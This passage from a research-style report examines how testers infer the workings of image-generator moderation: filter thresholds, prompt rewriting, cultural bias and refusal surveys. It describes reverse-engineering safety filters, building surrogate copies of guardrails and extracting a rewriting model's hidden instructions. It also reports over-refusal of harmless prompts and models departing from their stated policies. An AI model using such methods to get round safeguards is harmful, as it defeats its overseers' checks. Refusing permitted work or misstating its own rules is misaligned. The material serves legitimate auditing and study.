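where *c*ᵢ is a stored embedding and *t*ᵢ is the threshold for that concept. The thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.22. They look low on a scale that reaches 1, but the filter compares pictures with text, and CLIP usually gives even a well-matched picture and caption a similarity far below 1.

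Because each concept has its own threshold, a picture can fail on a concept other than the one it matches most closely. For example, a score of 0.205 passes if the concept's threshold is 0.21, but a score of 0.185 fails if the threshold is 0.18. The filter also stores three "special care" embeddings, which describe children. If a picture is close to any of these, the filter lowers the thresholds for the 17 main concepts.

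To recover the hidden text, Rando and colleagues used a dictionary attack. They ran lists of words through the same version of CLIP and looked for embeddings that matched the stored ones exactly, with a similarity of 1. The attack took about a minute of computing and recovered 15 of the 17 main concepts and two of the three special-care concepts exactly.

Their guesses for the remaining three had similarities between 0.93 and 0.95. They later learned of a list that confirmed the exact matches and supplied the missing phrases. It was in a little-known repository run by LAION, an organisation that publishes open datasets. One guess, with a similarity of 0.93, missed the most important part of the hidden phrase's meaning because it referred to a person rather than a child.

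All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sexual content, and none covered violence or gore. The researchers had already seen signs of this from outside, because the filter let their violent test pictures through. It also missed some sexual pictures it was supposed to block.

| Fact about the filter | Could accepted and rejected requests have shown it? |
|---|---|
| It blocks some sexual content | Yes |
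| It does not check for violence | Only for the kinds of picture tested, and only up to a statistical limit |
| It judges the finished picture | Probably, since one prompt can give both blocked and accepted pictures |
| It compares CLIP embeddings | No, because another type of image classifier could block the same pictures |
| It has 17 main concepts with thresholds from 0.18 to 0.22 | No |
| It lowers the thresholds for pictures close to the special-care concepts | No, and in many countries an experiment to look for this would be illegal |

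Acceptance data could also have led a tester to infer a rule that did not exist. Rando and colleagues requested a non-explicit picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The filter had no rule about politicians. It blocked pictures of Trump because CLIP placed them close to one of the hidden concepts, but from outside this would look like a rule protecting one politician.

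An overall refusal rate would have revealed even less. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports 4,620 black images, or 1.76 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 262,000. The filter clearly blocked some of them by mistake, including pictures of a "System Clock". The rate depends on the subjects the researchers chose, and a filter with 5, 17 or 100 concepts could have produced it.

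### Acceptance curves

A tester can learn more from a series of prompts that vary one property in small steps. Suppose a service sometimes mistakes red stains for blood. The tester requests images of strawberry jam spilled on a white tablecloth, varying the amount from none to six spoonfuls, and sends each version 40 times.

| Spoonfuls of jam | Accepted, out of 40 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
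| 0 | 39 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 38 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 35 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 26 | 65.0% |
| 4 | 13 | 32.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 2 | 5.0% |

An acceptance curve describes how the rate falls along such a series. A common choice is the logistic curve:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*x* − *m*)))

Here *x* is the number of spoonfuls, *m* is the number at which the service accepts half the requests, and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. With *m* at about 3.5 and *k* at about 1.35, the curve comes within two percentage points of every rate in the table.

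A text filter with fixed rules that checked only the user's prompt would make the pass rate drop suddenly from 100 per cent to zero. The gradual fall suggests that something varies between attempts, perhaps the revised prompt, the picture or the filter itself, but the tester cannot tell which from the curve. If the request for a clean tablecloth had passed only 80 per cent of the time, the tester would also have to consider technical faults or another stage that blocks requests regardless of the jam.

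The midpoint of the acceptance curve is measured in spoonfuls, so it can't be used on its own to work out the filter's score threshold. Suppose one service gives a clean tablecloth an average score of 0.15, adds 0.1 for each spoonful and blocks scores above 0.5. Another starts at 0.45, also adds 0.1 for each spoonful and blocks scores above 0.8. If scores vary in the same way around these averages, both services have the same acceptance curve, with a midpoint at 3.5 spoonfuls. More requests would locate the midpoint more precisely but wouldn't show whether the threshold was 0.5 or 0.8.

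No published study appears to have recovered a numerical threshold from a closed commercial image service. Villa and colleagues studied such a service in the most detail, but their 4.8-second boundary is a length of time rather than a filter score. The Stable Diffusion thresholds came from public code. The most likely exception would be a service that returns scores, such as Imagen, but those scores may not be the ones its filter uses.

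### How many requests a refusal rate needs

Refusal rates estimated from small samples can be badly misleading. *DALLE has surprising guardrails* (2024), a personal blog post, reports that DALL·E 3 refused the harmless prompt "dead cookies" 40 per cent of the time and attributes this to a filter that runs after the image is made. Random prompt rewriting could produce the same pattern. If the figure came from four refusals in ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 74 per cent.

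A run with no refusals at all also leaves room for a filter. Suppose a tester sends one prompt 60 times and the service accepts it every time. If the true refusal rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049.

The service could therefore still refuse the prompt about 5 per cent of the time. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper 95 per cent limit at about 3/*n* for samples larger than 30. For 60 attempts, that is 5 per cent. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A tester who wants more certainty can replace 0.05 in the calculation above with 0.01, which raises the limit for 60 attempts to 7.4 per cent.

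If a tester draws 60 different prompts at random from a larger collection, sends each one once and the service accepts them all, it might still refuse up to about 5 per cent of requests drawn from that collection. The same limit applies to a finding that a filter does not check for violence, if the evidence is 60 accepted pictures. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 acceptances without a refusal.

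Distinguishing two similar refusal rates takes many more attempts than most testers would guess. Suppose one prompt has a true refusal rate of 30 per cent and another has a rate of 40 per cent. The tester wants a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the rates are really equal (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the power). The usual formula for the number of attempts per prompt is

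*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60)]² / (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 356.

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and represent the chosen significance and power, and 0.35 is the average of the two rates. The tester would have to send 712 requests in total and should expect about 249 refusals. With only 60 attempts per prompt, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 21 per cent. Large differences take far fewer requests to detect, and 42 attempts per prompt are enough to distinguish 30 per cent from 60 per cent.

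Fewer attempts can be enough to sort prompts roughly. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of over-refusal, ran each prompt eight times on Chameleon-7B, an openly available model, and used the refusal rates to remove prompts that were too obviously safe. The cut-off varied by category, from one refusal in eight to eight in eight. A prompt with a true refusal rate of 5 per cent would have a 34 per cent chance of at least one refusal in eight attempts, so repeating the test would move some prompts near the lowest cut-off to the other side of it.

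Testers can also pool results from many prompts on the same subject. *CuRe* (2025), a study of cultural gaps in image generators, reports that DALL·E 3 returned 94.75 per cent of the requested pictures in its architecture category but only 33.5 per cent in its people category. Stable Diffusion 1.5 returned more than 98 per cent in both. The DALL·E 3 percentages are consistent with 800 requests per category, and chance would not explain so large a gap across that many requests. But each category contained only 50 subjects, so the requests were not independent tests. The rates suggest that DALL·E 3's moderation restricted many of the people in this collection, but they don't show whether names, clothing, faces or something added by prompt rewriting triggered it.

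### Copies of a guardrail

A tester can train a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate a service's decisions rather than estimate its properties one at a time. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained surrogates of the guardrails (safety systems) in three text services, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They started with an open language model, used the services' responses as feedback and concentrated on cases where the surrogate and the original differed. They report spending less than $85 on queries and reaching a "rule matching rate" above 0.92.

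The 92 per cent rate comes from a multiple-choice test about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, and does not measure how often the surrogate and the service agreed on requests. In a separate test, the surrogates distinguished harmless requests from malicious ones with 84 to 90 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 80 to 87 per cent when they were trained on one collection of malicious requests and tested on another. These tests measure whether the surrogate gave the correct label, so a surrogate that reproduced the service's mistakes would lose marks for them.

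Other results in the same paper show how much the apparent quality of a copy depends on the measure. On one set of requests, an automatic judge gave ChatGPT's responses an average toxicity score of 0.025 and the surrogate's 0.201. On another set, with a different judge, the surrogate scored slightly better than ChatGPT.

Direct agreement between the surrogate's decisions and the service's would be a better measure, but it can also make a poor surrogate look accurate. If a service accepts 920 of 1,000 requests, a surrogate that accepts everything agrees with it 92 per cent of the time but misses every refusal. Testers should therefore report agreement separately for accepted and refused requests, on prompts they did not use to train the surrogate.

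Even perfect agreement with a service's decisions would not identify the mechanism behind them. Tramèr and colleagues describe two kinds of multiclass logistic regression that calculate probabilities differently but choose the same label whenever their weights are the same. Nobody could tell from labels alone which kind a service used, but the researchers used the probabilities to infer that Amazon used one kind and BigML, another company that hosted models, used the other. Similarly, a single surrogate network could reproduce the combined decisions of an image service's text filter and image filter, and nobody could tell from it that there were two stages. Its predictions could fail as soon as the developer changed one of the filters.

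A model can learn to estimate whether a guardrail's decision was correct when given only the input and the decision. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested this on three openly available guardrails, used as stand-ins for closed ones. It trained a separate model for each because the guardrails made different errors on the same inputs.

*Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) tests whether a service uses a known guardrail or a derivative of it, with separate tests for the input and the output. Black-box tests may be better suited to this narrower question. The method is closer to the comparison of DALL·E with the Moderation API than to copying, and it works only if the tester already has the right candidate guardrail.

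A surrogate can still help a tester choose what to send next. If one surrogate imitates a blocklist, another imitates a classifier, and both match all the results so far, the most useful new prompts are those for which they predict different results.

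## What rewritten prompts reveal

A rewriting stage changes prompts without refusing them, so testers can't detect it by counting refusals. They have to look for traces of the new wording in the image or read the revised prompt, if the service returns it.

### Words on signs

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, published on 18 July 2022, described a technique for producing more varied pictures of people. OpenAI applied the technique "at the system level" when a prompt mentioned a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender, but did not explain how it worked. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

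The pictures of people could not settle the question either, because OpenAI could have produced a wider range of people by altering the model, changing how it sampled images or adding words to the prompts. Offert and Phan's *A Sign That Spells* (2022) describes a more telling experiment that a Twitter user, Andy Baio, posted the same day. He asked DALL·E 2 for a sign without specifying its text. It returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian", and Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to some prompts.

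The trick works because the generator receives the user's words and the added words as a single text, with nothing to tell them apart. An added word like "female" would normally describe the person in the picture. But if the user's text ends where the wording of a sign should follow, the added word completes the sentence, and the generator may draw it as lettering. The image can therefore reveal part of the rewritten prompt, even though the rewriting stage sends the user no message.

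New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that others found the same thing, including Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, who obtained a picture of a Black woman holding a sign reading "BLACK". Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated images rarely contained coherent text unless the prompt did. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the company modified "underspecified" prompts about people by adding a race and gender, with weights based on the world's population.

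That confirmation is stronger evidence than any number of shared pictures. The pictures show that additions happened but not how often, because people tend to share only the striking ones. According to Offert and Phan, Baio's prompt did not mention a person, so OpenAI may have applied the technique more widely than it announced.

A blank sign would have been weak evidence against hidden additions. If a service added words to half of its prompts, and the generator drew them as lettering in a fifth of those cases, only one picture in ten would show an added word. A tester who requested 30 pictures would have a 4 per cent chance of seeing no added words. Words added at the start of a prompt might never appear on a sign.

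### Google's explanation for Gemini

Google paused the generation of people in its Gemini app in February 2024, three weeks after launching the feature, because some of the pictures were historically inaccurate or offensive. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also begun to refuse some harmless prompts. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes.

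NPR attributed the Gemini controversy to an error in fine-tuning, which usually means further training that changes a model's weights. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote only that the company had "tuned" the feature, which could also describe new instructions for a rewriting model. He did not mention prompt rewriting. Some commenters claimed that added words had appeared on signs in Gemini's pictures too, but their reports were second-hand, and Google neither confirmed nor denied them in its statement. The public evidence for hidden additions is therefore weaker for Gemini than for DALL·E 2, although the Gemini controversy is often cited as an example.

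### Reading the revised prompt

When a system returns the revised prompt, auditors mostly don't have to guess whether a feature of the image came from the rewriting or the generator. In an example from Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation*, the machine-written prompt described elegant guests with champagne in a ballroom with chandeliers but did not mention diversity, and the picture showed little ethnic variety. From the picture alone, an auditor could not have known whether the revised prompt had included ethnically varied guests and the generator had failed to depict them.

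Services return rewritten prompts only under certain conditions. Google Cloud returns Imagen's rewritten prompt only when the original has fewer than 30 words, so a tester who uses long prompts could wrongly conclude that rewriting had stopped. xAI, the developer of Grok, began returning an empty field in about March 2026, although it still rewrote prompts. Villa and colleagues recommend that services stop returning rewritten prompts because attackers can learn from them, but this would also deprive bias auditors of their best evidence.

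The revised prompt is still the service's own account of what it did. A later stage could change the prompt's embedding, as InGuard does, and the revised prompt would not show that change.

### How much DALL·E 3 softened harmful prompts

Villa and colleagues used revised prompts to measure whether DALL·E 3 toned down harmful requests. They ran each original and its revision through OpenAI's Moderation API, which gave 11 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. They treated each set of scores as a vector, *O* for the original and *R* for the revision, and calculated two measures:

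theme similarity = cos(*O*, *R*)

absolute change = (‖*R*‖ − ‖*O*‖) / ‖*O*‖ × 100%

Theme similarity shows whether the mixture of harms stayed the same, while absolute change shows how far the overall level rose or fell. Suppose a prompt scores 0.8 for violence, 0.2 for harassment and zero for everything else. If rewriting changes the first two scores to 0.2 and 0.05, the similarity is 1 and the change is −75 per cent. If it changes them to 0.05 and 0.2, the level still falls by 75 per cent, but the similarity drops to 0.47 because harassment has replaced violence as the main theme.

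Of 42 harmful English prompts, DALL·E 3 accepted 33. Among these, the length of the score vector fell by a mean of 64.46 per cent and a median of 83.72 per cent. The gap between the mean and the median suggests that a few prompts were exceptions. Because a vector's length can rise by more than 100 per cent, even one exception could account for the gap. If 32 of the vectors had shrunk by exactly the median, the reported mean would result from the remaining one growing to about 6.5 times its original length.

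The number of prompts tried is also unclear. Villa and colleagues combined the 42 prompts with three prefixes, which makes 126 possible requests, and report 33 acceptances "in total". The acceptance rate could therefore be 79 per cent (of 42) or 26 per cent (of 126).

The researchers could measure softening only where DALL·E 3 returned an image, so if a later text filter blocked the revisions that remained harmful, their results would overstate the effect of rewriting. For example, suppose rewriting lowers the scores of five of ten prompts from 0.8 to 0.1 and leaves the other five unchanged, and a filter then blocks the unchanged five. The tester sees an average fall of 87.5 per cent, but the true average is half that. In the DALL·E 3 data, the mean fall would have been 51 per cent if nine rejected prompts had gone through rewriting with no change in score, and 17 per cent if 93 had.

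The published averages cover only accepted requests. ChatGPT may never have revised some of the rejected prompts, since OpenAI noted that it sometimes refuses to write an image prompt. Villa and colleagues found a leak in ChatGPT that exposed the revised prompt before the generator had finished, which could have helped recover the revisions of the other rejected prompts.

A lower score also does not guarantee a milder picture. In the study's example, a request for a photograph of a starving, injured child, the vector shrank by 97.81 per cent, yet the revised prompt still described a malnourished child with visible fractures. The classifier responded to the revision's gentler words and added sentence about empathy. Rewriting also makes prompts much longer, and the extra harmless detail might lower a score even if no harmful content is removed. A tester could check for this by adding the same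 amount of neutral detail to the original prompts and rescoring them.

### Everyday prompts in 15 languages

Most prompts are harmless, and rewriting changes those too. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) studied how rewriting portrays different countries. Its benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 English descriptions of ordinary subjects, such as a living room, spread evenly over 14 areas of life. The researchers submitted each description once without a location. They then added a place and translated the result into a language used there, covering 31 pairings of place and language across 15 languages. Native speakers checked the translations. Including the originals, the benchmark has 8,960 prompts.

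The researchers sent them all to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. They received 8,808, 8,960 and 8,855 usable pairs of images and revised prompts, respectively. OpenAI's interface let them choose the language model that rewrote prompts for GPT Image. They chose GPT-5.4 nano, so the results for that system depend on this choice and may differ from what ChatGPT users received.

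One randomly selected example shows the kind of addition users detected on signs in 2022. When the researchers asked DALL·E 3 for "a family", its revised prompt described an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father and three children who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. Another revised prompt placed an Australian opposition politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground.

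To measure how much naming a place changed the rewriting, Urman and colleagues calculated a markedness score:

markedness = 1 − cos(*e*₀, *e*ₚ)

Here *e*₀ is the embedding of the revised prompt when no place is given, and *e*ₚ is the embedding when the same subject is put in a particular place. The score is 0 if the two revised prompts have the same meaning, as far as the embedding model can measure. The United States had the lowest average on all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 on DALL·E 3. Middle Eastern and North African places also scored high.

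When a prompt named no country, the systems' rewrites were closest to those for the United States. But the American and British prompts were in English, like the prompts that named no country, while most of the others were not, so some of the difference may come from translation. This is a particular concern for GPT Image, which returned 52.6 per cent of its revised prompts in languages other than English. The researchers had to translate these into English before comparing them.

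Testing India in both English and Hindi helps to separate the effect of country from the effect of language. Nine of the ten most distinctive words that DALL·E 3 added for India were the same in both languages. At least in this case, the country influenced the added words much more than the language did.

### Flattened cultures

A high markedness score is not necessarily a fault, since a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago. Urman and colleagues therefore designed a second score to measure flattening, the repeated use of a few words for a place whatever the subject. They collected the words that rewriting had added and removed place names. They then gave a high weight to words that were frequent for one place and rare for the others, a standard method called TF-IDF. The flattening score is an average:

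flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of words added for a place that are distinctive, meaning their weight is in the top quarter for that system. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the ten most distinctive words. The score is the average of the two. If 18 per cent of the added words are distinctive and 90 per cent of the prompts contain at least one of the ten, the score is 0.54.

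Switzerland and the Nordic countries had the highest flattening scores. Swedish prompts for Finland scored 0.55 on GPT Image, and all three Swiss languages scored above 0.48 on every system. Only 15 to 22 per cent of the vocabulary for these places was distinctive, but at least one of the top ten words appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of their prompts. The worst cases were wealthy European countries, although the study's abstract describes flattening as something that happens to non-Western and non-Anglophone places. Some Arabic-speaking places had high markedness but only moderate flattening.

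The distinctive words themselves show what the scores leave out. These are the top four for a selection of places:

| Place and language | DALL·E 3 | GPT Image 1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Finnish | winter, snow, lake, northern | nordic, snowy, winter, snow | pine, nordic, snow, birch |
| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert | pyramid, palm, arab, desert | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas |
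| China, Simplified Chinese | han, uighur, hui, zhuang | neon, lion, skyscraper, information | dragon, skyscraper, noodle, bamboo |
| United States, English | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper |

For Finland and Egypt, the three systems added much the same stereotypes. For China, six of DALL·E 3's top ten added words were names of ethnic groups, while neither of the newer systems had any in its top ten. This looks like the effect of a rule in DALL·E 3 to vary people's ethnicity, applied within one country. The word "information" in GPT Image's list is probably a translation artifact.

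### Political prompts that DALL·E 3 refused

Refused requests returned no revised prompt, so some subjects are missing from these results. DALL·E 3's refusals were almost all in the politics category, where its refusal rate was 72 per cent for China, 66 per cent for Taiwan, 52 per cent for Ukraine with Ukrainian prompts and 50 per cent for Russia with Russian prompts. For the English-speaking places it was below 17 per cent. These rates are probably shares of the 100 images requested for each place, five for each of 20 political prompts, because shares of the prompts themselves would be multiples of 5 per cent.

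The researchers tried each DALL·E 3 prompt up to 25 times and, judging by the totals, 152 prompts failed every time. Random refusals are very unlikely to explain that. But every Chinese political prompt named a Chinese-speaking place and was written in Chinese, so the rates don't reveal whether DALL·E 3 reacted to the place or the language. Sending the same prompts in English would help separate the two.

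GPT Image refused no more than 20 per cent of prompts in any category. It mainly refused prompts about policing and crime, immigration and politics, and its refusals were not strongly concentrated in particular places. Imagen produced a picture for every prompt, but the researchers tried each one up to five times. A prompt that Imagen refused half the time would still produce a picture within five tries 97 per cent of the time, so the result does not show that Imagen never refused.

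### Testing revised prompts on open models

If a revised prompt mentions pyramids and the picture shows them, the rewriting may not be the cause, because the generator might have drawn them anyway. Across the three systems, only 33 to 46 per cent of the words most distinctive of a place's pictures were also among the most distinctive words in its revised prompts. To test whether rewriting changed the pictures, Urman and colleagues needed a generator they could run with and without the rewritten text.

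They used two open models that have no rewriting stage, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They took the English prompts for four countries and gave each model both the original and GPT Image's revision, keeping all the other settings the same. A vision-language model then described every picture in words, and the researchers calculated markedness from the descriptions. The medians were:

| Country | Flux, original prompt | Flux, revised prompt | SDXL, original prompt | SDXL, revised prompt |
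|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.583 | 0.660 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| India | 0.692 | 0.743 | 0.775 | 0.780 |
| United Kingdom | 0.588 | 0.698 | 0.647 | 0.708 |
| United States | 0.529 | 0.627 | 0.601 | 0.647 |

Markedness rose in all eight comparisons, and every rise was statistically significant except the one for India on SDXL. Flattening rose too, but some of the flattening scores in this experiment exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The researchers must have scaled them differently, so the scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

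The effect is easier to see in individual words. On Flux, the word "jack", presumably from "Union Jack", appeared in the descriptions of 11.7 per cent of British pictures made from original prompts and 39.8 per cent of those made from revised ones. "Desert" rose from zero to 14.3 per cent for Australia. India was a partial exception, because the open models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, while the revised prompts added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

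The researchers also ran a smaller test on Switzerland to separate the effects of rewriting and translation. They compared pictures from prompts in German, French or Italian with pictures from the same prompts in English, before and after rewriting. Rewriting the English prompts introduced words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen", while changing the language produced mostly unrelated words such as "billboard". This makes it less likely that the main result holds only for English-speaking countries, though Switzerland is just one case.

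Since only the text changed, the experiment shows that GPT-5.4 nano's revisions caused these two open models to produce more stereotyped pictures. OpenAI's own generator may respond differently to long prompts, so the effect there could be larger, smaller or absent. The researchers did not test revisions from DALL·E 3 or Imagen this way, so the evidence linking rewriting to the pictures in those systems is only correlational. The experiment also cannot show whether the stereotypes came from the rewriting model's training or from OpenAI's instructions to it, which developers would need to know before trying to remove them.

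A tester could run the same experiment inside some closed services. With Imagen, they could generate pictures with rewriting on and then off. They could also send both texts directly to GPT Image 1.5 while OpenAI still offers it.

### Instructions that a rewriting model reports

The instructions given to a rewriting model would explain many of these patterns, and some researchers have tried to extract those instructions from the model itself. Villa and colleagues recovered what appeared to be instructions from ChatGPT and from the DALL·E 3 API. Both texts prohibited pictures of public figures. The API text also encouraged diversity, which the ChatGPT text did not mention.

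The researchers warn that such a text may be incomplete or invented. They suggest repeating the request and comparing the answers, as they had to do with the API because its answers were inconsistent. But matching answers show only that the model reliably produces the same text. A language model trained on public documents about DALL·E 3 could produce a rule against public figures every time, whether or not its instructions contained one.

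Their other suggestion, to test whether the system behaves as the recovered rules would predict, is more useful, especially when the prediction is unusual. Given the recovered text that encouraged diversity, a tester would expect revised prompts to specify people's ethnicity, as the WORLDVIEW example of "a family" does. This supports the existence of some such rule, but not its exact wording.

Even a genuine rule may poorly predict what a model does. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four language models to describe their safety policies in 45 categories of harm, then tested whether the models followed those policies. In a separate step, the study classified each stated policy as absolute, conditional, dependent on how the user phrased the request, or too vague to test. The consistency score is the share of testable responses that matched the stated policy.

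| Model | Consistency score | Policies too vague to test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 13 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.245 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule was to refuse all requests for religious proselytising, but it complied with all ten test prompts in that category, including one for a post promoting Hinduism. All four models had the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories, so a tester cannot use one model's account of its rules to fill gaps in another's.

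The audit's detailed questions may have led the models to state firmer commitments than they otherwise would have. Mittal also describes the policy classifier as independent of the four models under test, but it was one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1. A second classifier, GPT-4o, gave the same classification for 86.7 per cent of the policies.

These scores are not error rates for recovered instructions, because Mittal's models had to describe habits learned in training, whereas a rewriting model is given its instructions as text and might copy them accurately. The audit is more relevant to how often a model follows its instructions, which a tester cannot learn from an accurate copy of them.

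A tester can use the revised prompts to check directly for a supposed rule, such as one that adds ethnicity only where the user leaves it out. The tester could send 100 harmless prompts about people whose ethnicity isn't specified, 100 that specify ethnicity and 100 with no people. If an ethnicity appeared in the revised versions of 90 prompts from the first group and was added to none of the others, the tester could report that behaviour without relying on the recovered instructions.

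## Surveys of refusals and outputs across services

Most of the tests described so far examine one service closely. A survey sends the same set of prompts to many services and counts refusals, images that break the rule under study (violating images) and images that don't (acceptable images). Differences in the results therefore can't come from the choice of prompts, but they could come from any other difference between the services, including how well each generator draws the subject.

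A survey should count refusals, images that break the rule, and images that don't. Refusals alone are a poor measure of strictness, as OpenAI's figures showed, and counting only violating images would make a service with a poor generator look well moderated. If a share *r* of requests is refused and a share *v* produces a violating image, the share of delivered images that break the rule is *v* / (1 − *r*).

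### Fourteen models and 201 protected subjects

For *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, researchers at Sony AI tested 14 image models in March 2026. They accessed 11 proprietary models over the internet and ran three open-weight models themselves. They chose 201 subjects (celebrities, fictional characters and company logos) and made nine prompts for each, or 1,809 in total. Three of the nine prompts named the subject. The other six described its appearance without the name, as a list of keywords, in up to 30 words, or in up to 60 words.

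A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, then judged whether each image contained a recognisable protected subject. An image can show a recognisable character without infringing, and the researchers say they make no legal assessment. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Refused | Protected subject recognised | Other image | Recognised, as a share of delivered images |
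|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% | 33% | 34% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% | 49% | 22% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% | 50% | 28% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% | 44% | 48% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% | 71% | 20% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% | 44% | 51% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% | 50% | 47% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% | 46% | 52% |
| Stability AI Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 41% | 58% | 41% |
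| FLUX.1-dev (open weights) | 0% | 34% | 66% | 34% |

Two more proprietary models from Stability AI also refused about 1 per cent of the prompts, and the other two open-weight models refused none.

DALL·E 3 and Nano Banana had the same refusal rate, but the judge recognised a protected subject in the output for 45 per cent of Nano Banana's prompts and only 18 per cent of DALL·E 3's. DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting may explain the difference, since it was partly meant to keep public figures out of pictures. DALL·E 3 may also have drawn the subjects less accurately. The survey didn't record revised prompts, so its data can't separate these explanations.

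Titan refused half the prompts, but the images it produced contained a recognisable subject as often as those from FLUX.1-dev, which refused none. However, the prompts Titan accepted were not a random sample, since most of those that named a subject asked for logos, which Titan rarely refused.

A low rate of violating images is weak evidence of moderation, as the results for celebrities show. Across all the models, celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories and by far the lowest recognition rate. Even without a filter, FLUX.1-dev drew a recognisable celebrity from only 1 per cent of the keyword lists. The researchers suggest that the descriptions were too generic, or that some developers had removed celebrities from their training data.

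The survey also lacked control prompts, so it can't show why Titan refused 66 per cent of the 60-word descriptions of superheroes and villains. The refusals may have been meant to protect particular characters, but Titan returns the same error code for intellectual property, violence and sexual content, and costumed fighters might trigger either of the last two filters. The researchers checked their prompts by hand and found nothing overtly explicit. Descriptions of invented heroes in similar costumes would have shown how many of the refusals depended on the character being someone's intellectual property.

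### Named and described subjects

Titan, Nova Canvas and Gen-4 Image each refused about 80 per cent of the prompts that named a subject, and nearly all of those that named something other than a logo. When the prompts only described the subject, the average refusal rate across all 14 models was 7 to 8 per cent. The Sony AI researchers write that the three strictest models refused named subjects two to five times as often as described ones. That fits Amazon's Titan and Nova Canvas, but Gen-4's overall refusal rate of 31 per cent implies that it refused only about 7 per cent of the descriptions, so it refused named subjects more than ten times as often.

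The simplest explanation for the gap is a text filter that reacts to names, such as a blocklist. An image filter could also produce some of it, because a name usually leads to a more recognisable picture. Averaged over all the models, the judge recognised a protected subject after about 50 per cent of the named prompts and 27 to 28 per cent of the descriptions. At those rates, an image filter that blocked every recognisable picture would refuse roughly twice as many named prompts as described ones. It could refuse nearly every named character only if the generator drew nearly all of them recognisably.

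The gap is therefore good evidence that some stage used the text, but not that the name itself caused the refusal. The named prompts also gave the subject's category and origin, such as the publisher of a comic, so a filter could have matched the publisher. A language model could also have identified the subject and refused without any list, as could an image filter that takes both the prompt and the picture as input. Adding a description after the name did not change the refusal rate at the three strictest models, but this rules out few of these explanations because the extra words described the same subject.

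A tester could isolate the effect of a celebrity's name by using it in a request that has nothing to do with the celebrity, such as a shop sign for a plumber who shares an actor's name. An image filter that looks for faces should not block the sign. If the service refused it but accepted the same sign with other names, the most likely explanation would be a check on names.

The researchers expected blocklists to cover famous subjects more than lesser-known ones, but the models refused famous subjects only 1.2 times as often. This is at most weak evidence against blocklists, because a language model picked the lesser-known subjects, so even they were familiar enough for it to name.

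Titan refused 29 per cent of the 30-word descriptions and 42 per cent of the 60-word ones, so it must have used more than a blocklist of names. It refused 39 per cent of the longer descriptions of celebrities, although the three open-weight models produced recognisable people from only 3 to 12 per cent of them. Unless Titan produced much better likenesses, a filter for particular faces would have had little to block. The text, or realistic pictures of people in general, may have triggered the refusals.

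### Similar rates within one company

Models from the same company tended to have similar refusal rates. The Sony AI researchers suggest that companies share filters between models, or that company policy keeps the models about equally strict. However, models with similar refusal rates can still refuse different prompts, as the two DALL·E models did.

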